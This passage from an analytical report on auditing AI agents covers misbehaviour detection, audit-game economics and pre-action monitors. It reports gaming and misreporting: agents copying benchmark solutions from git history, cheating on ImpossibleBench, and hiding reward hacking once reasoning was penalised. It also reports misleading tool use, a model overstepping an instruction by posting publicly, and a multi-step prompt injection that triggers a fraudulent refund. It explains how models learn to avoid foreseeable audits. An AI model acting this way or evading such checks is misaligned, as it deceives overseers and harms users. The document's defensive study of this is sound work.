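If Hodoscope ranked actions by this value alone, the top of the list might be fifty examples of one behaviour. It uses the value alone only for the first action. After that, it multiplies distinctiveness by the distance to the nearest action already on the list:

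$$\text{score}(i) = w(\Delta_g(x_i)) \times \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is the action's place on the map, $S$ is the set of actions already chosen, and $w$ turns the density difference into a weight between 0 and 1.

### A loophole in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes code from a software project and asks agents to write it again. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it and noticed a cluster of git-history commands that stood out for one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmark had left each project's old history in place, and the agent had found the original code there and copied it.

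After they reported the loophole, the maintainers closed it, and five models scored lower in new tests:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All ten scores are consistent with a test of 16 tasks. If there were 16, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks and each of the other models solved two fewer, and chance could explain part of these drops. The result for MiniMax-M2.5 is more convincing because the researchers had seen it copy code. Its running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it had to write the code itself.

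The researchers then measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching a clear case of misbehaviour. They added two collections with known problems. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, and they compared GPT-5's runs on these with its runs on the original, solvable tasks. On SWE-bench, they compared IQuest-Coder-V1, the model that had looked up the official fix, with four other models. These are the average positions of the first clear case:

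| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |

The figures for random reading reflect how common each problem was. Clear misbehaviour made up 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on Commit0, but only 1.1% on ImpossibleBench and 3.3% on SWE-bench. Hodoscope reached the first case 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. Comparing groups is the method's central idea, but it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two collections, the misbehaviour was common enough for Hodoscope to find it by looking at the densest parts of the map.

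These tests favoured Hodoscope in some ways. The researchers ranked actions only within the group they knew had the problem, whereas a reviewer without that knowledge would have to read the other groups' lists too. They also used a program with fixed patterns to decide what counted as misbehaviour. A person who finds `git log` third on a list might think it routine, as Claude did, though seeing on the map that one model uses it much more than others would at least prompt them to ask why. The Commit0 loophole was new, but people had already reported the same trick on SWE-bench, so its discovery is weaker evidence that a reviewer would recognise a completely unfamiliar harm.

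### What the comparison misses

Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare, and someone has to choose groups in which the problem occurs at different rates. If all 15 models had copied from the git history equally often, the cluster would not have stood out for any of them. A company that uses one model for one kind of work could compare this month's runs with last month's, but a harm its agents caused equally often in both months would not stand out.

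Behaviour that occurs in very few runs may not form a visible cluster, so a reviewer could easily miss the single upload of the contact list in the invented invoice run. The summaries can also leave out the one detail that distinguishes a harmful upload from a routine one. Because Hodoscope summarises actions one at a time, the three $3,100 transfers that together broke a spending limit in Yang's experiment would probably appear on the map as three ordinary payments.

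Much of what stands out is harmless, since models also differ in legitimate habits, such as how they look for bugs. People therefore have to read examples and decide which are harmful. In each of the three collections, the researchers did this in less than ten minutes, reading no more than 12 actions. Hodoscope reduces how much people have to read, but a language model still reads every action to write the summaries. That step accounted for most of the roughly $35 cost of processing 11,855 actions.

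### Searches that start from a broad question

Other open-ended methods vary in how much people specify beforehand. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, specified a good deal by having a language model check 1,634 transcripts for six broad categories: broken instructions, tool failures, recovery from errors, attempts to verify results, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts. These categories determined where the model looked but not exactly what it would find. In eight cases, for example, web agents had found the benchmark's own answers online. The team also found agents taking actions that would be disastrous in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card.

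The logs also showed that one test agent's built-in examples included real tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the agent's runs, which they had to exclude. People validated the model's work by reading a sample of the logs it had flagged. This measures false alarms, but it can't reveal harms outside the six categories.

Kirgis and colleagues began without a finished list of faults to check for. They suspected only that the airline tasks in τ-bench were making agents look less capable than they were. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Reading the logs from those tasks helped them write instructions for AI judges. The judges were given each log and the official answer, but not the grade, and decided whether the agent deserved to pass.

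The researchers checked the results by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and another eight had database or grading errors.

The benchmark's score estimates how likely an agent is to succeed at a task in all of five attempts. Averaged over 13 models, it was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so including the faulty tasks nearly halved the score. These averages imply that agents scored under 2% on the faulty tasks. Almost all of the increase therefore comes from dropping tasks that hardly any agent passed, which is fair only if those tasks were faulty. Another team had independently found many of the same faults, which supports the result. But Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks that agents failed, so they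 were less likely to notice faults that let agents pass.

### A cue instead of a category

Reviewers can also start from a sign that something went wrong, without specifying what it might be. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI judges at OpenAI looked for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considered whether the model had done something to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

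In one case, the user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the model wrote one that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. In another, the model kept promising to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do. Newer judge models detected such problems more accurately than older ones, so this kind of search may improve as models do.

The cue works only if the user reacts, so it would miss an agent that crashed a charity's website without bothering its own user.

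### Looking for new failures before release

OpenAI also searches for unfamiliar misbehaviour in models before releasing them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. An automated audit then looks for types of misalignment that are not on OpenAI's list. People still direct the audit to look for misalignment, but they don't have to invent the situations in which a new type might appear.

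The same method can be used with coding agents, but letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the audit is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original run and a copy of the code, a third model could not reliably tell the simulated runs from real ones.

In the ChatGPT traffic it studied, OpenAI identified one new type of misalignment, which it called calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search. A user might believe an answer came from a source when the model had only calculated it. A reviewer who asked whether the model had used its browser would not have caught this, because the model did use the browser.

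OpenAI reports that its audit "would have surfaced" calculator hacking before release, but it tested this afterwards, when its staff already knew about the behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this limited evidence because it rests on one relatively common behaviour. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

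### Building the categories from the logs

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, specified no categories at all. Grounded theory is a method from the social sciences, dating from the 1960s, in which researchers develop categories from their material instead of testing ones they brought to it. Software called AutoTraceGT uses language models to do this in three stages:

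1. In open coding, a model goes through each run and labels what happens in two to five words, with a short quotation as evidence.
2. In axial coding, a model groups the labels from a batch of runs into categories and notes how the categories are related.
3. In theoretical coding, a model uses the finished list of categories to explain why runs succeed or fail.

After each batch, AutoTraceGT merges new categories into existing ones where it can and adds the rest to the list. It stops coding new batches at saturation, when two batches in a row add almost nothing to the list.

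Lu and colleagues tested this on three collections of runs in which experts had already classified the failures. AutoTraceGT's categories covered 74% to 91% of the experts' types. It also found types of failure missing from the experts' lists, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out. The experts had sorted failures by the part of the agent at fault, and this failure fell between planning and action.

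GPT-5 matched the categories, and language models did all the coding, so a blind spot that the models share could affect both steps. A model that treats `git log` as routine would probably label it as ordinary research. When the software merges categories, it may also fold a new harm into a familiar one, such as "looks up background information". The list can then reach saturation without the harm appearing on it. Lu and colleagues advise treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

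### Failures that appear only in use

None of these methods can find behaviour that is absent from the logs, and some behaviour appears only after testing. For example, OpenAI's tests missed failures that its long-running model later showed in internal use. In one internal run, the model was asked to find a faster way to train a small language model, following the rules of a public contest. It was told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. Instead, it posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, because the contest rules called for that.

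OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, which may help explain why existing tests had not captured the failure. If a model always stops after a few minutes, a test can't record what it would do in its second hour of trying.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It recommends giving a new model to a few users first, watching it closely, and being ready to withdraw it. This is the company's own account and it gives no total number of failures, so it is evidence that failures the tests didn't cover do occur, but not of how often they occur.

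### Estimating what is still unseen

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next incident will be of a type nobody has seen. If $n$ is the number of incidents in a random sample and $n_1$ is the number of types that occur exactly once in it, then

$$P(\text{the next incident is a new type}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

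Suppose reviewers sort 500 incidents by type, and 12 of them are the only one of their type. The next incident then has about a 2.4% (12/500) chance of being a new type. To see why, imagine that a randomly chosen one of the 500 had arrived last. Its type would have been new to the reviewers only if no other incident shared it, which is true of 12 of the 500.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. If ten other types appeared exactly twice, its standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 1% or 4%. The 2.4% covers all unseen types combined, which could be a few fairly rare types or thousands of extremely rare ones, and it doesn't measure how serious they are. It is a share of incidents, not of runs, so if one run in 200 contains an incident, only about one run in 8,300 contains an incident of a new type.

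Good–Turing assumes that reviewers drew the incidents independently and at random, and that the next incident comes from the same population. Hodoscope's lists aren't random samples because they favour distinctive actions, and neither are AutoTraceGT's batches, because the software chooses them based on the categories it already has. If one software fault causes thirty incidents in an afternoon, those incidents are not independent. A new model or tool can also introduce types of incident that were impossible when reviewers took the sample.

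The estimate also depends on reviewers noticing that something is an incident and that it differs from the types they know. A reviewer who thinks `git log` is routine won't count it among the 500, so the 2.4% doesn't include harms of that kind. The estimate also changes with how reviewers define types. If they put all 12 one-off incidents into a category called "other", it falls to zero, even though the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

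Williams and colleagues used a different method to limit how common an unseen type of misalignment could be. They audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new types. They had assumed in advance that the audit would catch any type that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. A type that occurred in 0.00286% of conversations would be expected about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. For ten such types, the chance that at least one would occur fewer than ten times is at most 5%. If the assumptions held, they could therefore be 95% confident that no new type was as common as 0.00286%.

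Perfect recall is a strong assumption, and the evidence offered for it is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking. If the audit treated some harmful behaviour as routine, that behaviour could occur thousands of times in the sample without changing the result.

### Turning a discovery into an audit question

After finding a new harm, a team can sometimes remove the opportunity for it, as Commit0's maintainers did. Otherwise, it can add an audit question. "Did the agent run `git log`?" would flag a great deal of ordinary work, so a better question is "Did the agent copy its solution from the project's history?" Kirgis and colleagues suggest narrowing a question by reading examples to learn what reviewers could confuse with the behaviour, then checking the labels on runs that nobody used to write the question.

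OpenAI adds each important new type of behaviour to its list and keeps the instructions for detecting it constant, so that it can compare rates before and after a release. Calculator hacking is now one of the 20 categories it tracks. Even with a definition, the behaviour was hard to predict. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

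A team can also add examples of the new harm to a monitor's general instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried this with four monitors that already had instructions to look for cheating and a rule that changing the tests is never acceptable. In under ten minutes, they picked six actions from Hodoscope's clusters on ImpossibleBench, and they added comments on why these were cheating. The last two columns give recall at a 5% false-positive rate:

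| Monitor | AUC before | AUC after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

GPT-4o-mini had the largest gain in AUC, 6.5 points, but still caught no cheating at that false-positive rate. GPT-4.1 improved on both measures. GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the four, became much worse. It had done very well with only general instructions, so a capable monitor can recognise a lot of cheating without examples. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus on a few specific patterns and rely less on its own broader reasoning. They tried only one set of six examples, and others might work better.

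A team with a strong monitor may be able to avoid this loss by asking the new question in a separate call and leaving the general instructions unchanged. It can also run the same question on its archived full logs to learn how long the harm has been going on.

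## What changes when agents can anticipate the audit questions?

Reviewers missed calculator hacking because nobody had thought to look for it. They can also miss harm because someone has worked out where they will look. Economists study this problem in crime and tax evasion with the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

### The inspection game

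Suppose an agent gains $g$ from a violation that nobody detects and loses $L$ if an auditor catches it. The auditor opens each run with probability $a$, and an audit recognises the violation with probability $s$. On average, violating does not pay when

$$(1 - as)\,g - as\,L \le 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \ge \frac{g}{s(g+L)}$$

If $g = 1$, $L = 9$ and $s = 0.6$, the auditor needs to open at least $1/(0.6 \times 10)$, or about 17%, of the runs. This would catch only one violation in ten, but the penalty is large enough that a violation isn't worth the risk. A sample meant to deter can therefore be much smaller than a random sample meant to find a rare harm.

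If $s$, the share of violations that audits recognise, is below 10%, the agent in this example gains from a violation even when the auditor opens every run. For a harm that the questions don't cover, $s$ may be zero, and then no audit rate deters it. An agent that knows the questions can choose a violation they don't cover.

An auditor can respond by rotating the questions. Suppose each audit asks just one question, drawn at random from a list, and each question covers a different kind of violation:

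| Questions on the list | Chance that an audit recognises a given violation | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 2 | 30% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% |
| 6 | 10% | 100% |
| 7 | 8.6% | No rate is enough |

With these payoffs, rotation can deter up to six kinds of violation with one question per run. Asking all six questions in every audit would bring the rate back down to 17%, but each audit would take more work.

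Incentives also affect the auditor. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between a "solver" that may misbehave and an auditor that pays for each check. If a check costs 1, a catch is worth 20 and false alarms cost nothing, the auditor breaks even when 5% of runs contain a violation. Below 5%, an auditor who considers only these payoffs stops checking, and the solver again gains from misbehaving. A heavier penalty lowers the audit rate needed to deter violations, but it doesn't change the auditor's 5% break-even point.

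### Spending a fixed number of audits

An auditor can avoid this cycle by committing to a policy in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) derives the best policy for an office that pays people according to what they claim about themselves. The "agents" in the paper are applicants for benefits or credit, who know the audit policy before they decide whether to lie.

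Suppose 1,000 applicants can claim $100, $200 or $300, and a liar who is caught loses $500. If everyone were honest, 600 would claim the lowest amount, 300 the middle and 100 the highest. If the office audited 20% of the middle claims and 40% of the highest, either lie would be worth $100 on average, no more than an honest claim for the lowest amount. The office would need only 100 audits.

But if all 1,000 applicants claim $300, those 100 audits cover only a tenth of them. A lie is then worth $250, which is more than anyone with a lower entitlement would get by being honest. Lying remains worthwhile because so many applicants lie that each liar is unlikely to be audited.

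Das and colleagues judge each policy by the worst such pattern that could persist. They proved that there is a threshold for the budget:

$$\text{threshold} = \text{applicants} \times \frac{\text{highest payment} - \text{second-highest payment}}{\text{penalty for falsely claiming the highest}}$$

In the example, the threshold is 1,000 × 100/500, or 200 audits. At or below it, a situation where everyone claims the highest payment can persist under any policy, and the office does best to spend every audit on that claim. Above it, the office can stop this by announcing that it will spend every audit on the highest claim if too many people make it. With 250 audits, a false $300 claim would be worth only $175 if everyone claimed $300, so people entitled to $200 would rather tell the truth.

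When the budget is above the threshold, the best policy skips the lowest claims and audits the others at rates that make every lie equally profitable. Claims that pay more therefore get more audits, unless the penalties differ enough to offset this. The policy may still allow some lying by people at the bottom. A computer can find the best policy quickly, in time that grows with the square of the number of possible claims. Larger penalties can replace some of the audits.

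The result is a reason not to divide audits evenly among an agent's actions when some violations are much more tempting than others. However, Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a lie, and leave unreliable audits as an open problem. The office also sees every claim before it decides what to audit. In an agent's log, a harmful upload may look like any other upload, and a harm that no audit question covers has no category to which the auditor could assign a rate.

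### What acts as the penalty for an AI model

The modern economic theory of deterrence builds on a 1968 paper by Gary Becker, who argued that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. This reasonably describes a company that runs agents, because the company can lose money or customers. It's less clear what an AI model loses when an auditor later finds a violation in its log.

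For a model, the comparable pressure comes mostly from training. Agarwal and colleagues call an agent "incentivized" toward a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, and the model need not think about rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which of these pressures make a given trait more common during training.

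Models can also respond to incentives described to them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gave models a choice of reports about the factors behind their answers. Under one rule, the chance of an audit depended on what the model reported, and under another it did not. When models were shown the expected payoff of each report, they overwhelmingly chose to suppress factors under the first rule and to be truthful under the second. When they were given only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. So these models acted on payoffs that had been calculated for them, but were much worse at working out the payoffs themselves.

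The same experiment shows that when reviewers use an agent's own account to decide which steps to check, the agent can reduce scrutiny by reporting less. A partial fix is to guarantee some checks whatever the agent reports. With a minimum audit rate of 10%, the agent chose to report truthfully in 98.4% of 600 simulated cases.

In the inspection game's formula, frequency and severity are also interchangeable, so raising $L$ from 9 to 99 would cut the required audit rate from 17% to 1.7%. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off during training. They trained small language models on scores from a flawed reward model, a program that grades answers. They replaced some of these scores, chosen at random, with more accurate ones and deducted a fine if the flawed score had been far too high.

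The expected fine (the audit probability times the size of the fine) was the same in every condition. Becker's theory predicts that every combination of audit probability and fine size would then deter equally well. Instead, raising the audit probability from 2% to 20% improved the models' win rate with independent AI judges by about four percentage points, and rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits.

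One likely reason is that a model in training learns only from penalties that actually appear in its score, whereas a person can be deterred by the threat of one. In the study's main training setup, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt. The chance that at least one of the eight was audited was 15% at a 2% audit rate, compared with 83% at a 20% rate.

Random audits were also as effective, per audit, as audits aimed at suspicious answers. Under the targeted rule, the researchers found slightly more answers than expected just below the threshold that triggered an audit. They call this a first sign that models can learn to avoid a rule they can anticipate. Economists have found the same pattern among taxpayers and firms near tax thresholds.

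The study's flawed reward models failed to penalize answers that agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion, but they didn't reward them either, and training left the habit of agreeing almost unchanged. One reward model, however, preferred confident, specific answers, and models trained on its scores invented details about nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things in 97% to 100% of tests. A harm that the audit questions don't cover may therefore persist without growing if nothing in training rewards it. It is more likely to spread if it also helps an agent score well, for example by letting it finish tasks faster.

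The models had one to two billion parameters and answered single prompts, and the audits were part of their training. The experiment is therefore evidence about how audits shape a model while it learns, but only indirect evidence about reviews of finished agent runs.

### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty changed what a model disclosed. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were forms of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

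Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that the 61% refers to the frequency of terms related to hacking. Features of the solutions that suggested hacking had meanwhile become 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
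|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A reviewer who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that the problem shrank by more than half. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty had suppressed these mentions in the other run. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google gave it as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

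OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) is more hopeful about the same kind of evidence. It reports that leading models have little control over what they write in their reasoning, which makes that reasoning more useful to monitors. But a model that can't hide its reasoning on request may still write differently after thousands of rounds of training. Control also varies between models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

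### When a question becomes part of training

The same problem can affect any audit question. Suppose 100 runs in 1,000 contain a certain harm, and a monitor with 60% recall flags 60 of them. The developer trains the model to avoid flags, and in the next 1,000 runs the monitor flags only 20. Setting false alarms aside, at least two explanations fit:

| | Runs with the harm | Recall | Runs flagged |
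|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| After, if the harm became rarer | 33 | 60% | 20 |
| After, if the harm became harder to recognise | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Training reinforces anything that lowers the number of flags, and both changes do. The developer can't tell them apart from the monitor's results, because training can change the monitor's recall and an earlier measurement may no longer hold. The developer needs evidence that wasn't used in training, such as human review of unflagged runs or records of real-world outcomes. Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it also examined the solutions.

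An audit question can influence a model even if nobody puts it into the reward. A developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags has selected for a low score on that question, and so has a team that keeps rewriting an agent's instructions until the alerts stop.

Researchers who train models to be easier to monitor try to keep the judge used in training separate from the monitors used in evaluation. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), one AI judge supplied the training rewards, and three different monitors evaluated the result on a benchmark separate from the training data. This evaluation is more independent than one that reuses the training judge, though different AI monitors may still share blind spots.

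Another approach is to train the monitor alongside the agent so that it adapts as the agent does. Agarwal and colleagues did this with one model that wrote code and another that checked it, adjusting the rewards for both as their behaviour changed. Their system reduced false or unsupported output on programming tasks by up to 52% compared with the best alternative they tested. A monitor trained this way still needs an outside check, because its record of catches doesn't include problems that both models have learned to overlook.

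### Publishing the questions or keeping them back

When an auditor publishes its questions, developers learn what to prevent and users learn what the auditor has checked. A developer who doesn't know that the auditor objects to agents emailing strangers won't know to fix an agent that does it. Outsiders can also challenge a badly worded question, such as one that counts every address the agent looked up as a violation. Deterrence also requires some disclosure, because a penalty can't influence a company that doesn't know about it.

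Once audit questions are published, anyone can train or adjust an agent against their exact wording. The agent's score will improve, but the improvement may not extend to similar harms that the wording doesn't cover. Results on withheld questions are better evidence of how the agent behaves without that preparation.

Withholding questions also has drawbacks. The public has to trust that the hidden questions are sensible and that the auditor applies them fairly, and a developer may face consequences under a rule it could not have known. A question also stops being secret once the auditor explains a failure in enough detail for the developer to correct it. Rotating questions keeps some of them unfamiliar but makes it harder to compare results over time.

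Auditors can publish the rules, the penalties and the overall audit rate while keeping the exact test questions and the random selection of runs secret. The inspection game doesn't depend on a secret audit rate, and the applicants in the model by Das and colleagues know the whole policy. Publishing a sharp threshold is riskier because agents or companies can stay just below it. Auditors can reduce that risk by also auditing a random sample of runs below the threshold.

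Auditors can also write new questions after the agent has finished. Neither the agent nor its developer could have prepared for the exact wording, provided the log is complete and unaltered. But if the developer uses the findings to train the next model, the auditor will need a different question to measure whether the harm has really become less common.

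## How should a fixed review budget be divided?

A company that reviews its agents' runs pays for the review and also for the harm that the review misses. A simple model, with invented prices, makes the trade-off explicit. If there are $N$ runs and harm $h$ occurs in a fraction $f_h$ of them, then

$$\text{total cost} = \text{review cost} + N\sum_h f_h\,(1 - r_h)\,D_h$$

where $r_h$ is the chance that the review finds a case and $D_h$ is the damage that finding it would have prevented. For an unasked harm, $r_h$ may be close to zero however much the company spends on its existing questions. A company that ignores other people's losses will use a smaller $D_h$.

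Suppose the company has 100,000 runs of about 30,000 tokens each and pays $1 per million tokens. Scaling up the costs that Nagarajan and colleagues measured gives these totals:

| Review | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Eight questions, rereading every log for each one | 24 billion | $24,000 |
| Eight questions, using ledgers | 4.8 billion | $4,800 |
| A ninth question, using the same ledgers | 210 million | $210 |
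| An open-ended reading of 3,000 random runs | 90 million | $90 |

The random sample uses less than 2% as many tokens as the ledger design and less than half as many as a ninth question. These figures assume that an AI model does the reading.

### A ninth question or a random sample

The sample covers only 3% of the runs, so it contains few cases. Its main value is that the company can learn from a single case what to look for in the other 97%.

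Suppose the ninth question covers a harm that occurs in one run in 10,000, so the archive contains 10 cases. Each costs $500 if the review misses it, and the review finds 60% of them. Asking the question then saves 10 × 0.6 × $500, or $3,000.

Suppose an unasked harm also costs $500 per case, and the reader recognises 60% of the cases in the sample. Once the reader has recognised one, the company writes a new question, which finds 60% of the cases in the archive. If the harm occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, the expected saving in dollars is

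$$\left[1 - (1 - 0.6p)^{3000}\right] \times 0.6 \times 100{,}000\,p \times 500$$

The part in square brackets is the chance of discovering the harm, and the rest is what the new question then saves.

| The unasked harm occurs in | Cases in the archive | Chance of discovery | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 1,000 | 100 | 83% | $25,000 |
| 1 in 3,800 | 26 | 38% | $3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 16% | $490 |
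| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2% | $5 |

Under these assumptions, the sample is worth more than the ninth question if a harm that none of the questions cover occurs in more than about one run in 3,800. The company doesn't know whether such a harm exists, so it should multiply the saving by its estimate of the probability that one does. For a harm that occurs in one run in 1,000, the sample is better if the company thinks the harm is at least 12% likely to exist. An estimate that high is more plausible just after a change of model or tools than after a year of clean samples from the same agents.

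No affordable sample is likely to reveal a harm that occurs once in a million runs. Even an open-ended reading of the whole archive, which takes 3 billion tokens, would have only a 6% chance of revealing it, because the archive probably doesn't contain a case. Yet if each case would cost $10 million, the expected damage over 100,000 runs is $1 million, far more than any review in the table costs. The company would do better to remove the access that makes the harm possible, or to check the action before it happens.

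### The people who check the alarms

Staff time can cost much more than tokens. Suppose a person who earns $60 an hour takes five minutes to check each alarm, so each alarm costs $5. If the ninth question wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, which cost $5,000 to check. That is more than the $3,000 the question saves. With these numbers, the question is worth asking only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.56%.

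The sample also becomes more expensive, because an open-ended reader tends to raise more false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on HINTBench imply a false-positive rate of about 24%, so 3,000 runs would produce about 720 false alarms, costing $3,600. If a harm that no existing question covers occurs in one run in 1,000, the sample would still save about $17,000 overall, even with a 1% false-positive rate for the new question.

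Alarms also tire the people who check them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. The agent asked them to approve its commands, and the experimenters once replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

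These are a company's figures about its own product, and the testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files. But the figures suggest that, besides taking five minutes to review, a false alarm makes the reviewer more likely to dismiss the next real one.

### Checks just before an action

A review after the run can't undo a file leak or recover a payment that the bank won't reverse. In the cost model, $D_h$ is then close to zero for that run, and finding the harm helps only with later runs. To prevent such harms, a company has to spend part of its budget on checks before the agent acts.

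*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines when such a check is needed. A boundary action is a complete, pending message or tool call that could change or inform something outside the agent's system, alter a file or record that outlasts the run, or deliver a final result. Reading a file doesn't count. The definition depends on what an action could do, so it avoids the gap that a preset list of dangerous tools has when someone forgets to include one. An auditor sees the instructions, the log so far without the agent's reasoning, and the pending action, then decides whether to pass or block the action.

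This selectiveness saves a lot of reading. The runs in the study each have about 25 tool calls but only about three boundary actions. If a monitor rereads the log so far at each check, and the checks are evenly spaced through a run of 30,000 tokens, three checks take 10,000 + 20,000 + 30,000 = 60,000 tokens. Under the same assumptions, checking before each of 25 tool calls takes 390,000 tokens. For 100,000 runs, the totals are 6 billion and 39 billion tokens.

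#### Tracing each part of the pending action

Liu, Han and colleagues tested auditors on prompt injections that take several steps to work. In one, an agent was reconciling a shop's refunds. The response to a legitimate refund included a planted claim that an earlier refund to another customer had never arrived. The agent checked the order, the amount and the payee, which were all genuine. It then sent that customer a second refund of $3,612.59 and finished its report as usual.

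The researchers collected 479 such attacks on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and paired each with a harmless run of the same task. These runs contained 3,112 boundary actions, of which 1,140 advanced an attack. Their own auditor, called PAA, handles each action in three stages:

1. It lists the passages that an attacker could have written and what the user asked for.
2. It splits the action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount. For each part, it identifies which text supplied the value and which text led the agent to choose it.
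3. It blocks the action if a passage that an attacker could have written made an important, unjustified difference to one of these parts. The passage must also either have steered the agent without authority or conflict with other evidence in the log.

A program checks that the passages PAA quotes really appear in the log, but a language model makes the judgements. With Claude Sonnet 5 as that model, PAA did much better than ARGUS, an earlier auditor that also traces where actions come from:

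| Auditor | Agent | Attack actions blocked | Other actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | Claude Code | 86.1% | 6.0% |
| PAA | Codex | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| ARGUS | Claude Code | 44.1% | 32.5% |
| ARGUS | Codex | 47.3% | 15.8% |

ARGUS doesn't judge final messages, which explains part of the difference. On tool calls alone, it blocked 75% and 78% of the attack actions, but also 48% and 20% of the other actions. PAA's results depended on the model it used. With GPT-5.5, it blocked 89% of the attack actions and 22% of the other actions on Claude Code, and 68% and 14% on Codex.

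Blocking every action that drew on text an attacker could have written would have stopped at least 84% of the harmless actions, because ordinary work also draws on such text, in emails, files and web pages. PAA avoids most of these false alarms by checking what the text contributed. With Claude Sonnet 5, it still interrupted 5% to 7% of the harmless runs that contained an action it could interrupt, and withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of all harmless runs.

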